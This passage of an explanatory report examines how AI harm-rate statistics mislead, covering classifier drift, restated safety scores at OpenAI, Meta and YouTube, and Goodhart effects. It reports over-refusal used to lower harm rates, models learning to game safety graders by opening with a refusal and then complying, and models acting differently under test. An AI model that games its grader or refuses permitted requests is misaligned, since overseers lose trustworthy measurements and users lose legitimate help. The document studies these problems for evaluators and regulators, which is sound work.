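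Even with a known denominator, there may be too little data. Severe crashes are so rare that researchers may need hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show a difference in safety. Severe chatbot harms may pose the same problem, and even a company with very many conversations will have few confirmed cases to compare.

The proposed solution is an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what a comparison assumes, which evaluators should agree on before anyone interprets the data. The contract starts from the claim being made. If a regulator wants to say that chatbot A exposes teenagers to less self-harm content than chatbot B, the contract would define self-harm content, specify whether the rate is per teenager or per response, and require both companies to measure after their filters. It would also explain how to allow for differences in what teenagers ask the two chatbots, and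 give someone outside the companies enough access to check the result. Much of this has to be in place before launch, because a company can't later recover information it never logged.

One could reply that regulators can't wait for perfect data and that imperfect counts are still useful for monitoring. If a chatbot's rate of flagged self-harm responses jumps from 5 to 50 per 100,000 the day after an update, the company should investigate at once, even if nobody knows the true rate. The classifier and most of the users are the same as the day before, so many of the errors that would spoil a comparison with another company stay roughly constant. Lin and colleagues agree that regulatory reports and logs remain valuable for detecting incidents and improving systems. They object only to using these records for another purpose without checking that they are suitable for it.

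The position paper leaves open the harder question of how large a difference between two companies must be to be meaningful despite these mismatches, and it has no new data on how much they distort a comparison. For harm rates, there is some evidence about one mismatch, the choice of classifier. Bin Safi's graders differed by a factor of two to three on the same responses, even with the smallest models excluded. If one company reports three times the harm rate of another, the choice of classifier alone could therefore explain the difference, even if both companies counted the same kind of conversation.

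## How rates change when the classifier changes

A company that compares its harm rate only with its own earlier rates doesn't have to account for another company's classifier, but what its own rate means can still change over time. This change, called drift, can happen when vendors update classifiers, companies rewrite their policies, users find new ways to say things, or reviewers get new training.

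### Four kinds of drift

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 responses, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier flags 80 of the harmful responses and 20 harmless ones, so the company reports a harm rate of 1.00%. Each row after the first shows the effect of one change to this starting point.

| Change | Harmful responses | Recall | Specificity | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80% | 99.8% | 1.00% |
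| A more accurate version of the classifier | 100 | 90% | 99.9% | 1.00% |
| A narrower policy, which the classifier follows | 70 | 80% | 99.8% | 0.76% |
| A new kind of harmful content | 150 | 57% | 99.8% | 1.05% |
| Reviewers who notice more harm | 120 | 70% | 99.8% | 1.00% |

The new classifier flags ten more harmful responses and ten fewer harmless ones, so the rate happens to stay the same. Improving only recall would have raised the rate, and improving only specificity would have lowered it.

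Under the narrower policy, the company permits 30 responses that it used to count as harmful. Users see the same responses as before, but the rate falls by about a quarter. If the company had changed the policy but not the classifier, the rate would have stayed at 1.00%, and the flags on the newly permitted responses would have become false alarms.

New content has the opposite effect. Here 50 more responses are harmful, but the classifier flags only five of them because they use slang that was rare in its training data. The reported rate barely changes, even though the number of harmful responses has risen by half.

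In the last row, better-trained reviewers find 20 harmful responses that their predecessors missed, four of which the classifier had already flagged. The flagged share stays the same because the classifier hasn't changed, but the classifier's measured recall falls. A rate based on the reviewers' labels would rise from 1.0% to 1.2%. The flagged share will probably rise too once the company retrains the classifier on the new labels.

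### Scoring last year's conversations again

Suppose a company reported a harm rate of 1.0% last year, using classifier A, and reports 0.7% this year, using classifier B. To find out how much of the fall comes from the switch, it can run an overlap test, which applies B to last year's sample. If B gives 0.75% for last year, 0.25 percentage points of the fall come from the switch and 0.05 from everything else.

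"Everything else" might be a safer chatbot, a new group of users who mostly want help with spreadsheets, or chance. If the company sampled 100,000 responses each year, then B flagged 750 of last year's and 700 of this year's. With samples of that size, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in five even if nothing had changed.

If the company revised its policy when it switched, the 0.25-point difference includes the effect of the revision. If B takes its policy from the prompt, the company can separate this effect from that of the new model by running B on last year's sample with last year's policy. If that gives 0.9%, the new model accounts for 0.10 points and the new policy for 0.15. Human labels are still needed to determine whether A or B is closer to the truth.

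The company can also reverse the test by running A on this year's sample. If that gives 0.9%, the classifier accounts for 0.2 points of the fall and everything else for 0.1. The two versions of the test can give different results because A and B disagree more about some kinds of conversation than others, and the mix of conversations has changed. A careful company would report both results.

The first version needs last year's conversations and the second needs a working copy of A, and both can be hard to keep. Users delete conversations, and EU data-protection law generally lets companies keep personal data only for as long as they need it. Deletion can also skew the remaining sample. Suppose users have since deleted 10% of the conversations that A flagged last year but only 2% of the others. B would then flag about 0.69% of the remaining conversations, and the company would conclude that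 the change of classifier explained the whole fall in the rate and that harm had, if anything, risen slightly. If the company still had A, running it on the same conversations would give 0.92% instead of the original 1.0%, which would show that the sample had changed.

OpenAI estimates its live rates from de-identified traffic, in line with its privacy policy. Removing personal details makes conversations easier to keep, but a classifier that looks for leaked names and addresses may then find fewer of them.

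Keeping A is simple if it is an open-weight model, because the company can store a copy. If A is a hosted service, the vendor decides how long it stays available and whether it changes.

### The Perspective case

Researchers learned that harm rates change when the classifier changes from their experience with Perspective, a free toxicity service run by Google's Jigsaw unit. For years it was a standard tool for measuring how often language models wrote toxic text. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored texts that other researchers had already scored with Perspective.

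RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether a model will continue them in a toxic way. By September 2020, the Perspective classifier had rated 21,744 of the prompts toxic. In February 2023, it rated only 11,676 of them toxic, a fall of 46% for identical text.

Many of the changes look like corrected mistakes. The old version scored a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, at 0.87, and the new one scored it at 0.01. Scores for some prompts with inventive swearing rose from around 0.1 to around 0.8. The newer scores were probably better, but anyone who compared a model tested in 2020 with one tested in 2023 would have mistaken Perspective's improvement for an improvement in the second model.

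HELM, a public comparison of language models, scored each model when it was added and kept the result, so its table mixed scores from different versions of the Perspective classifier. The benchmark was less than a year old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models' answers in April 2023, but the toxic share still changed for 13 models, and 24 moved in the ranking. Of two OpenAI models, text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and rose from 35th place to 23rd, while text-davinci-002 fell three places although its score of 10.1% hadn't changed. The least toxic models hardly moved, and the large jumps further down happened partly because the models' scores were close together.

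The team also found that measured toxicity depends on which texts are rescored. Perspective had originally labeled both the toxic prompts and the toxic continuations. Rescoring only the continuations made the models look less toxic. Rescoring the prompts as well made them look more toxic again, especially on toxic prompts, presumably because that group no longer included the milder ones. A company that reports harmful responses per risky request has the same problem if it uses one classifier to identify both.

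Perspective didn't offer its old versions, so nobody could rerun them. Jigsaw also told users that it couldn't announce every update. The team recommended that benchmarks keep a control set, a fixed group of texts to score again whenever they add a model. If the control set's rate changes, the classifier must have changed, since the texts haven't. A company could do the same every month at little cost. But a control set won't reveal a new kind of harm, because it contains only old texts.

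Jigsaw will run Perspective until 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for the measurement tools that whole research fields use. Anyone with a series of rates based on Perspective has until the end of 2026 to score a sample with both Perspective and its successor. Otherwise, the old series will end without any link to the new one.

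### Restated scores at OpenAI and YouTube

In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI says that readers should generally not compare its table with scores from earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. Two earlier cards show how large the differences can be. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from December, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), from March, both give results for GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.2 Instant on difficult prompts. These are the shares of answers that the grader judged unsafe:

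| Category | GPT-5.1, December | GPT-5.1, March | GPT-5.2, December | GPT-5.2, March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 14.7% | 34.4% | 17.3% | 16.8% |
| Self-harm | 7.5% | 12.6% | 6.2% | 7.7% |
| Hate | 10.3% | 4.1% | 19.8% | 14.9% |
| Sexual content | 8.3% | 7.0% | 7.3% | 7.4% |

In December GPT-5.1 looked slightly safer than GPT-5.2 on illicit requests, but in March it failed twice as often. The December card called this category "illicit", but GPT-5.1's score matched its score for non-violent illicit requests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), so the two were probably the same test. The March card warns that older models' values "may vary slightly", but GPT-5.1's rate rose from 14.7% to 34.4%, which is more than a slight change. The models may have changed as well, since OpenAI tests the latest version of each, and readers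 can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model, the prompts, the policy or the grader.

The ranking on violent illicit requests changed again in May. In March, GPT-5.1 had failed about half as often as GPT-5.3, but in the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reported almost the same failure rate for both, 7.9% for GPT-5.1 and 7.5% for GPT-5.3.

Dated versions of a model make it easier to spot when a test has changed. OpenAI first reported a failure rate of 49.3% for the 15 August version of GPT-5 on the test of emotional reliance. A month later it reported 31.2% for what appears to be the same version, so the test had probably changed. In both sets of figures, the failure rate fell by about 95% from that version to the next. Relative improvements can stay the same even when a change of test means the absolute rates can't be compared, though the figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 show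 that they don't always.

Some changes to classifiers correct errors. When OpenAI checked GPT-5.2's failures on self-harm images by hand, it found that the grader had marked acceptable answers as unsafe, and it planned to fix the grader later. That fix would improve the model's score without changing the model. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's poor score on hate to requests to translate hateful text, and its policy allows such translations.

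OpenAI addresses much of this by running older models through the current tests and reporting their results beside the new model's. This is a form of overlap test, and it makes comparisons within one table much more reliable than comparisons between tables. OpenAI can do this because it still has the older models, but last year's harm rate for live conversations can be recalculated only if somebody kept those conversations.

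Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* is a public record, kept since 2018, of corrected errors and new definitions in YouTube's enforcement figures. After finding software bugs, Google raised its count of comments removed in the third quarter of 2023 from 842.8 million to 893.6 million, and cut its count of reinstated videos from 31,183 to 26,483. It published the corrections in May 2024, so the public figures were wrong for months.

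New definitions usually apply only from a certain quarter onwards. Since the second quarter of 2025, Google has counted a channel only once per period even if it broke several rules, so a drop in terminated channels that quarter could result from the new counting method. It also moved some terminations for deceptive practices from "misinformation" to "spam". Early in 2025 it tightened its rules on online gambling, which slightly raised YouTube's violative view rate, the share of views that are of videos that break its rules. Google's note gives the cause of the increase but not the earlier rate under the new rules, so readers can't remove the effect from the series.

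### Meta before and after January 2025

Meta uses human labels for its main harm rate rather than relying on a classifier alone. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, the company samples views of content on Facebook and Instagram, and people label each sampled post under its current policies. Meta publishes the share of views that went to violating content, with a range for sampling error. This method avoids drift in a classifier, but both the policies and the labelling have changed since January 2025.

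That month Meta loosened its hate-speech rules and began to rely more on user reports for less severe violations. It also raised the confidence its automated systems needed before removing a post. In February, in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025), it said that it had seen no meaningful effect on prevalence so far. The clearest later movement was in violent and graphic content on Facebook, which Meta followed from Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026):

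| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | (Before the new rules) |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content; efforts to reduce mistaken removals |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

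The rate tripled in a year and a half, and Meta says some of the rise was real. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes another increase to the company's efforts to make fewer mistakes. But the rate more than doubled between the first and third quarters of 2025, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rise largely to how people labelled the samples. Meta gave no figure for the effect of labelling, which it could have measured by having the newly trained reviewers relabel a sample from an earlier quarter.

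If better training makes reviewers find more violations, the earlier figures were too low. This had already happened at Meta in 2024, when better training raised the measured rate of violent content, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024). The published ranges don't cover this kind of error. On Instagram, the rate for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, well outside the sampling range. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to labelling.

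Meta has handled such changes better in the past. *Corrections and adjustments*, its log of changes, records that in early 2023 Meta changed how it calculated the share of violations it found before users reported them, and published two quarters of figures under both methods. In 2021, it revised an earlier prevalence figure for violent content from 0.05–0.06% to about 0.07%. In *Getting better at measurement* (2022), Meta said it would adjust past data where feasible to keep comparisons over time meaningful. But the log's last entry is from August 2024, so it includes none of the 2025 labelling changes.

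In March 2026 Meta said that its next reports would use AI tools to measure prevalence. The overview of the next report credits language models with removing more nudity from Facebook, where the rate fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. It doesn't mention the new measuring tools, so it's unclear whether Meta had started using them. If similar models both removed posts and labelled the samples, the posts they failed to remove could also go uncounted in the rate.

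The hate speech rate is harder to interpret because the definition of hate speech changed. Suppose 300 of every million views were of posts that broke the old rules, and the new rules permit the posts that drew 100 of those views. With less enforcement, views of the still-banned posts grow from 200 to 300 per million, and views of the newly permitted ones grow from 100 to 200. The platform reports 0.03% in both years, but by the old rules the rate has risen to 0.05%. SMEX, a digital-rights group, made a similar argument about Meta's first figures after the change, saying they probably understated less severe harm.

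Counts from outside Meta suggest an increase, at least for one group of targets. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, counted 6,900 hateful comments aimed at US lawmakers before the change and more than 30,000 after it, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. Meta replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025," as quoted in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026).

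Both statements could be true. Comments aimed at lawmakers are a tiny part of what people see on Meta's platforms, and a count can rise because people post more comments of every kind. Meta's rate also uses the new definition, and a comparison within 2025 begins at about the time the rules changed. A better test would be to label samples of views from 2024 and 2025 under the 2024 rules, but only Meta has the views.

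When a definition has become narrower, a rise in the rate is easier to interpret than a stable rate. If a platform counts fewer kinds of post as violations and the rate still rises, the rate under the old definition must have risen too, unless people saw less of the newly permitted posts or the labelling became stricter, and Meta's labelling of violent content did change.

### Freezing the classifier or updating it

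A company could avoid many of these problems by never changing its classifier. The rates would be comparable, but they would gradually come to measure only the harms that the classifier's developers knew about. Suppose 1.0% of responses are harmful in the first year. In the second year, familiar harms fall to 0.8%, but a new kind appears in another 0.5%, which brings the total to 1.3%. The frozen classifier catches 80% of familiar harm and 10% of the new kind, while an updated one catches 80% of both. Leaving false alarms aside, they would report:

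| | True rate | Frozen classifier | Updated classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1.0% | 0.80% | 0.80% |
| Second year | 1.3% | 0.69% | 1.04% |

With the frozen classifier, the measured rate falls 14% even though harm has risen 30%. A regulator that required a fixed method to keep rates comparable would wrongly conclude that harm had fallen. The updated classifier gets the direction right here, but only because it classifies familiar harm exactly as the old one did, which nobody would know without running both.

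For most purposes the better rule is to let companies update their classifiers and require them to report one period under both the old and new methods. Statistical offices do something similar when they replace the goods in a price index. The company can then link the two series by multiplying the old one by the ratio of the new rate to the old rate in the shared period, though each link adds some error. If each link has a random error of about 5% and a company changes its classifier every six months, the error after four years will be about 14%. That is small enough to judge whether harm has doubled, but not whether it has fallen by a tenth.

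Linking also assumes that the ratio between the two methods' rates is roughly the same from year to year. In the example, the classifiers agree on the first year's responses but differ by half on the second year's, because of the new kind of harm. If the company linked the series using only the second year, it would raise the first year's rate to about 1.2% and report a fall. Before the company calculates any link, someone should read a sample of the responses that only one classifier flags. This is the quickest way to find out whether the new classifier is detecting a real harm or producing a new kind of false alarm.

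## What happens when a company is judged by its own score

A company can have good reasons to change its classifier, and an honest change can raise or lower the harm rate. But if a low rate helps the company, for example by ending an inquiry, the people who decide how to measure harm also benefit when the rate falls.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes the danger of judging a company by its own score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it was meant to monitor.

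Police forces judged by the share of crimes they solve have shown both effects. Some put off recording complaints until they had solved them, which made the statistic wrong. Some burglars got lighter sentences by confessing to extra burglaries, probably including ones they hadn't committed, which made the justice system worse. A chatbot company could likewise end up with a rate that misses harm, or with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything difficult.

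### Choosing the best of ten

Suppose a company tests ten candidate models, each with a true harm rate of 2%. Each test uses about 2,200 responses, which gives a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. By chance, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 1.5% on average, because the lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution falls about 1.54 standard errors below the mean. If the company releases that model and publishes its score, it will report almost a quarter less harm than the model produces, even though every test was fair.

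James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their example, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, the option with the highest estimate among three equally good ones looks, on average, 0.85 standard errors better than it is. The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to their original figures.

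The remedy is to test the chosen model again on new prompts and publish the second score, which will average 2%. But a second test doesn't help if the company chose a lenient grader, because the grader will be just as lenient again. *REFLECTOR* (2026), a paper on making models resist jailbreaks, used four judges to score the same saved responses to one type of attack. The strictest judge gave a failure rate of 5.4%, and the most lenient gave 0.85%. The paper's main results use the strictest. A company that tried all four and published the lowest rate would have cut its reported failures by more than four fifths without changing the model.

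To prevent this, the company has to choose its grader, threshold and test prompts before it sees the results. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) used a rule they had fixed in advance to set the confidence threshold for Jev, a commercial safety judge, at 0.93. For a new version of Jev, the same rule would have lowered the threshold to 0.86, but only because of one or two calibration examples. They kept 0.93 after checking that it still met their accuracy requirement.

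### Training a model on its own grader

Companies often train a model to give answers that get high scores from another program, called a reward model. If the reward model has faults, the model being trained can learn to exploit them.

Gao and colleagues measured how far a score can diverge from what it is meant to measure when a model is optimised against it. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score, which represented human judgement, rose at first and then fell.

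In one method, the language model writes many answers and the reward model picks the best. The true score then follows the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original behaviour (the square root of the KL divergence), and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d). More training data for the reward model improved the true scores and reduced over-optimisation.

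Well-behaved random noise in a reward model's scores can't alone explain the fall, because it would only make optimisation improve the answers less than the scores suggested, not make the answers worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" for the stage at which a higher measured reward means a lower true one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve for methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as a stand-in for the truth.

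These experiments were about the general quality of answers. Lee, Moon and colleagues studied safety by training two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to lower the probability of harm that Jev assigned to their answers. Two judges not used in the training checked the results, and people labelled a sample from two of the Llama runs.

The training reduced harm, including harm that Jev missed. In the main Llama run, answers that Jev confidently passed but an outside judge considered harmful fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. This share fell in all 11 runs of this kind, significantly in seven. But the harm that Jev could detect mostly fell faster, so Jev missed a larger share of the remaining harm.

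Training a model can make an earlier measurement of a classifier's recall out of date. Suppose a classifier catches 90 of 100 harmful answers before training. Afterwards only 30 harmful answers remain, and it catches 24 of them, so its recall has dropped from 90% to 80%. A company that still assumed 90% would estimate about 27 harmful answers instead of 30. The error is small here, but when recall falls, using the old figure always makes the training look more successful than it was.

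A different reward did more damage. The researchers gave Llama a reward of 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. According to the main outside judge, the harm that Jev confidently passed then rose by 1.5 percentage points in one run and 1.7 in the other. Llama's failure rate on HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a company that published only that result would have reported a clear improvement.

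The obvious remedy is to grade the model with a different judge from the one used in training. *DACE* (2026) uses Qwen3Guard in training and GPT-4o for some of its tests. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a method for resisting attacks spread over several messages, used five benchmarks and five judges kept out of training. One version of the method came first or second in all 25 combinations of judge and benchmark, while another fell outside the top two in nine.

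But outside judges can make the same mistakes. Before any training, Jev confidently passed 30 harmful responses in a human-labelled test set, and Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 15 of them. If the two classifiers' errors had been independent, they would have shared about three. In the sample from the trained models, Jev confidently passed ten responses that people labelled harmful, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them. Outside judges can also overestimate harm. Of the responses that Jev passed and the main outside judge flagged as possibly harmful, people considered only 13.3% harmful. These figures are rough because the two annotators often disagreed, but they are a good reason to have people label some of the trained model's answers.

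Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and changing the grader won't correct for that.

### Answers that only sound safe

Chatbots usually apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so a grader can learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as judges on 2,303 pairs of answers to safety-related prompts. In one experiment, they paired each answer with a copy that differed only in beginning with an apology. A good judge should have called every pair a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy so often that its net preference was 97, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 100 means it always chose the apology. Most of the other judges also favoured the apology, but Command R chose the copies without one more often.

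The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, where the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding apologies to one model's answers raised its win rate by up to 15 points. A carefully chosen panel of three judges did better overall than the individual judges but was still sensitive to apologies. Judges that agreed more with people weren't necessarily harder to fool, so a vendor's accuracy figure doesn't rule out this fault.

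These judges were from 2024, but some later ones have similar weaknesses. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed sentences to 600 saved replies, which they left otherwise unchanged. For one judge, a single added sentence turned 19.9% of correct "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" ones. The same sentence hardly affected several other judges, and none of the sentences had much effect on one specialised safety classifier. Telling the weak judge to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content cut its error rate to 1.7%, so this kind of fault can be easy to fix once found. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) describes a routine check for it, which is to remeasure a judge's misses and false alarms after changing only the style of the answers.

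A model can learn to exploit such a weakness during training even if nobody intends it to. When Lee, Moon and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard, the share of responses to harmful prompts that WildGuard confidently passed but one outside judge considered harmful rose from 0.95% to 2.01% in one run. Most of the responses behind the rise began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. The other outside judge labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, and nobody checked them by hand. If the first judge is right, the model had learned to make harmful responses sound safe.

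### Moving harm to another category

Suppose a company finds 200 hateful responses and 100 harassing ones in a month. It then decides to count insults aimed at one person as harassment even if they mention the person's religion, which moves 80 responses from hate to harassment. The hate rate falls by 40% and the harassment rate rises by 80%, but users see the same responses as before. If the company is under pressure only about hate speech, it may publicise only the fall in the hate rate.

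A regulator can detect this kind of move from the total, unless the responses go into a category that the company doesn't count. A middle label, such as "controversial" in Qwen3Guard, can be such a category. Lee, Moon and colleagues counted "controversial" responses as safe in their main measure because they wanted to study only clear harm, which was reasonable because they disclosed it. A company should publish the count for every label, including "other", and show how the new rules would classify the previous period's responses. A regulator could then see that the 80 responses had moved from hate to harassment.

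### Refusing more

The easiest way to lower a chatbot's harm rate is to make it refuse more requests. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, usually doesn't count as harm. The table shows two ways a company might improve the same chatbot:

| Version | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 5% |
| More cautious | 10% | 20% |
| Better at recognising harmful requests | 10% | 5% |

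The two new versions are equally good if judged only by harm rate. If 1,000 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, the cautious version prevents 100 harmful answers and refuses 14,850 more harmless requests. The extra refusals might be worth it if the harmful answers concerned biological weapons, but probably not if they were mild insults. A regulator can't make that judgement without knowing both the harm rate and the share of harmless requests refused.

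Lee, Moon and colleagues found a trade-off of this kind when they trained Qwen on Jev's scores. Qwen's failure rate on HarmBench fell from 24.0% to about 5% in both runs. But its refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, rose from 17.9% to 47.8% in one run and 76.9% in the other, even though the training rewarded it for answering harmless prompts. The trade-off isn't inevitable, because the same training made Llama safer on HarmBench and reduced its refusals of these harmless requests.

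*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared 134 models from many companies on eight benchmarks and found the same pattern. Models that did well on two tests of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. The researchers call the underlying trait "refusal strictness". High scores on the two harmful-request tests may therefore largely reflect a general readiness to refuse.

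A model can refuse often without refusing the right requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biological research prompts. Kimi K2.6 refused most often but hardly distinguished dangerous requests from legitimate ones. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but distinguished them better.

AI agents have the same problem. Every safeguard tested in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) made agents refuse harmless tasks substantially more often. Of the 40 benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 24 measure only safety, so an agent that refused every task could score very well on many of them.

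Social media platforms face a similar choice when they remove posts. Meta said violent content on Facebook rose in early 2025 partly because the company was trying to reduce mistaken removals. To judge whether the change was worthwhile, readers would need to know how many mistaken removals it prevented.

Companies can reduce over-refusal by rewarding helpfulness in training. In *SafeSearch* (2025), a search agent trained this way refused fewer than 15% of 300 OR-Bench prompts, while a version trained without the helpfulness reward refused more than twice as many. The over-refusal rate also needs careful definition. The OR-Bench grader counted one answer as a refusal even though it offered safe alternatives that the researchers considered helpful. A company could also make its over-refusal rate look good by testing only harmless requests that no chatbot would refuse, such as cake recipes.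 The harm rate and the over-refusal rate should come from the same version of the product, with the same safeguards, and the harmless requests should include some that a chatbot might refuse.

### Publishing only the good results

A company can mislead readers with accurate figures if it chooses which ones to publish. Suppose it measures 20 categories of harm each year, all with a true rate of 2% and the same standard error of 0.3 points as before. The true rates stay the same, but by chance about ten of the measured rates fall. If the company publishes only those ten, readers will see an average fall of about a third of a percentage point. Publishing the same categories every year, including those that got worse, would prevent this.

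A company can also choose tests on which its models would have improved anyway. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then compared that score with results on various safety benchmarks. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether they repeat common misconceptions. A company could train a larger model, do no additional safety work and report progress on both. But most of the bias tests had low correlations with capability, and more capable models tended to do worse on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer (−0.67).

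A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate with capability. If a more knowledgeable model gives fewer dangerous answers about medicine doses, its users are safer. But the better score is poor evidence that the company's safeguards improved.

Later research suggests that the link between capability and safety scores depends heavily on the measure. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports that, on R-Judge, models' scores on a general knowledge test correlated at 0.71 with their balanced accuracy but only 0.16 with their specificity. The correlation with specificity had been 0.85 among the first nine models tested, so small samples can be very misleading. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that more capable models are riskier on some agent benchmarks.

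*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, adds to Khan and Hadfield-Menell's evidence that tests of the same kind of safety can rank models differently. Tests of the same capability tended to agree. A company that wants to show progress on one kind of safety may therefore be able to choose a test on which its model does well.

Some companies do publish unfavourable results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. It also covers both sides of the trade-off between safety and helpfulness, saying that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones, but it gives no figures for either.

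### Telling manipulation from ordinary optimisation

There is little public evidence that AI companies deliberately manipulate their safety rates. The experiments above show how a rate can become misleading, but in most of them researchers were trying to make models safer or to find faults in graders. Outsiders would have trouble detecting manipulation, because they seldom see the graders and thresholds that a company tried and rejected. This is a reason to ask companies for records, but it doesn't justify assuming that they are dishonest.

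A company also has good reasons to use its own classifier. It has the most data on how its users talk, including slang and new kinds of abuse that an outside vendor may never have seen. It has to use the same definitions in training and testing. If its policy permits translations of hateful text, for example, a test that counts them as failures would penalise the model for following the policy.

When training and testing share a definition of harm, the model learns the rules used in the test. If they share a classifier, the model can learn the classifier's mistakes too. A shared taxonomy has a narrower drawback, since training and testing both miss any harm that isn't on the list.

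Automated scoring can be acceptable even in both training and testing if people check it. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used language models to produce both the rewards and the test scores. The researchers then rated 150 responses themselves, without knowing which model had written each one or how the judge model had scored it. The judge's agreement with them was 0.786, close to their agreement with each other (0.807). They concluded that the judge could track changes during training, but they didn't rely on it for absolute levels of harm. A company could run the same check on its own model and limit its claims in the same way.

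If the gap between the company's classifier and human reviewers widens after training, that is evidence of over-optimisation but not of intent, since honest training can cause it. An honest company could also easily make 12 changes to its classifier of which at least 11 lower the harm rate, although this would happen only about once in 300 times if each change were equally likely to raise or lower it. Staff who review only flagged responses, as OpenAI did when it checked GPT-5.2's failures on self-harm images, never find harmful responses that the classifier missed, so every correction they make lowers the rate. Reviewing a sample of unflagged responses as well would give the company a chance to find errors in both directions.

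Evidence of intent has to come mainly from what the company knew when it made its choices. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact judge version, prompts and scoring rules for every evaluation. If those records are dated and include abandoned attempts, they can show whether the company chose its grader before or after it saw the scores. If a company tried five graders and published the lowest rate without mentioning the others, that would suggest intent. The evidence would be stronger if its staff had already warned that the chosen grader missed serious harm.

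## What platform transparency reports have shown

Social media platforms have published figures on harmful content for longer than chatbot companies have, so outsiders have had more chances to compare those figures with each other and with other evidence. Platforms began reporting voluntarily and chose what to count. They commonly reported how much content they removed, how much of it they found before a user complained, and how often people viewed content that broke the rules.

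### What the voluntary numbers measure

A removal count is the easiest of these measures to produce, because the platform only has to add up its own actions. Between November 2025 and January 2026, for example, Meta removed over 344,000 ads for "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of people. The count shows that advertisers tried many times to promote these apps, but not how many more of these ads Meta missed.

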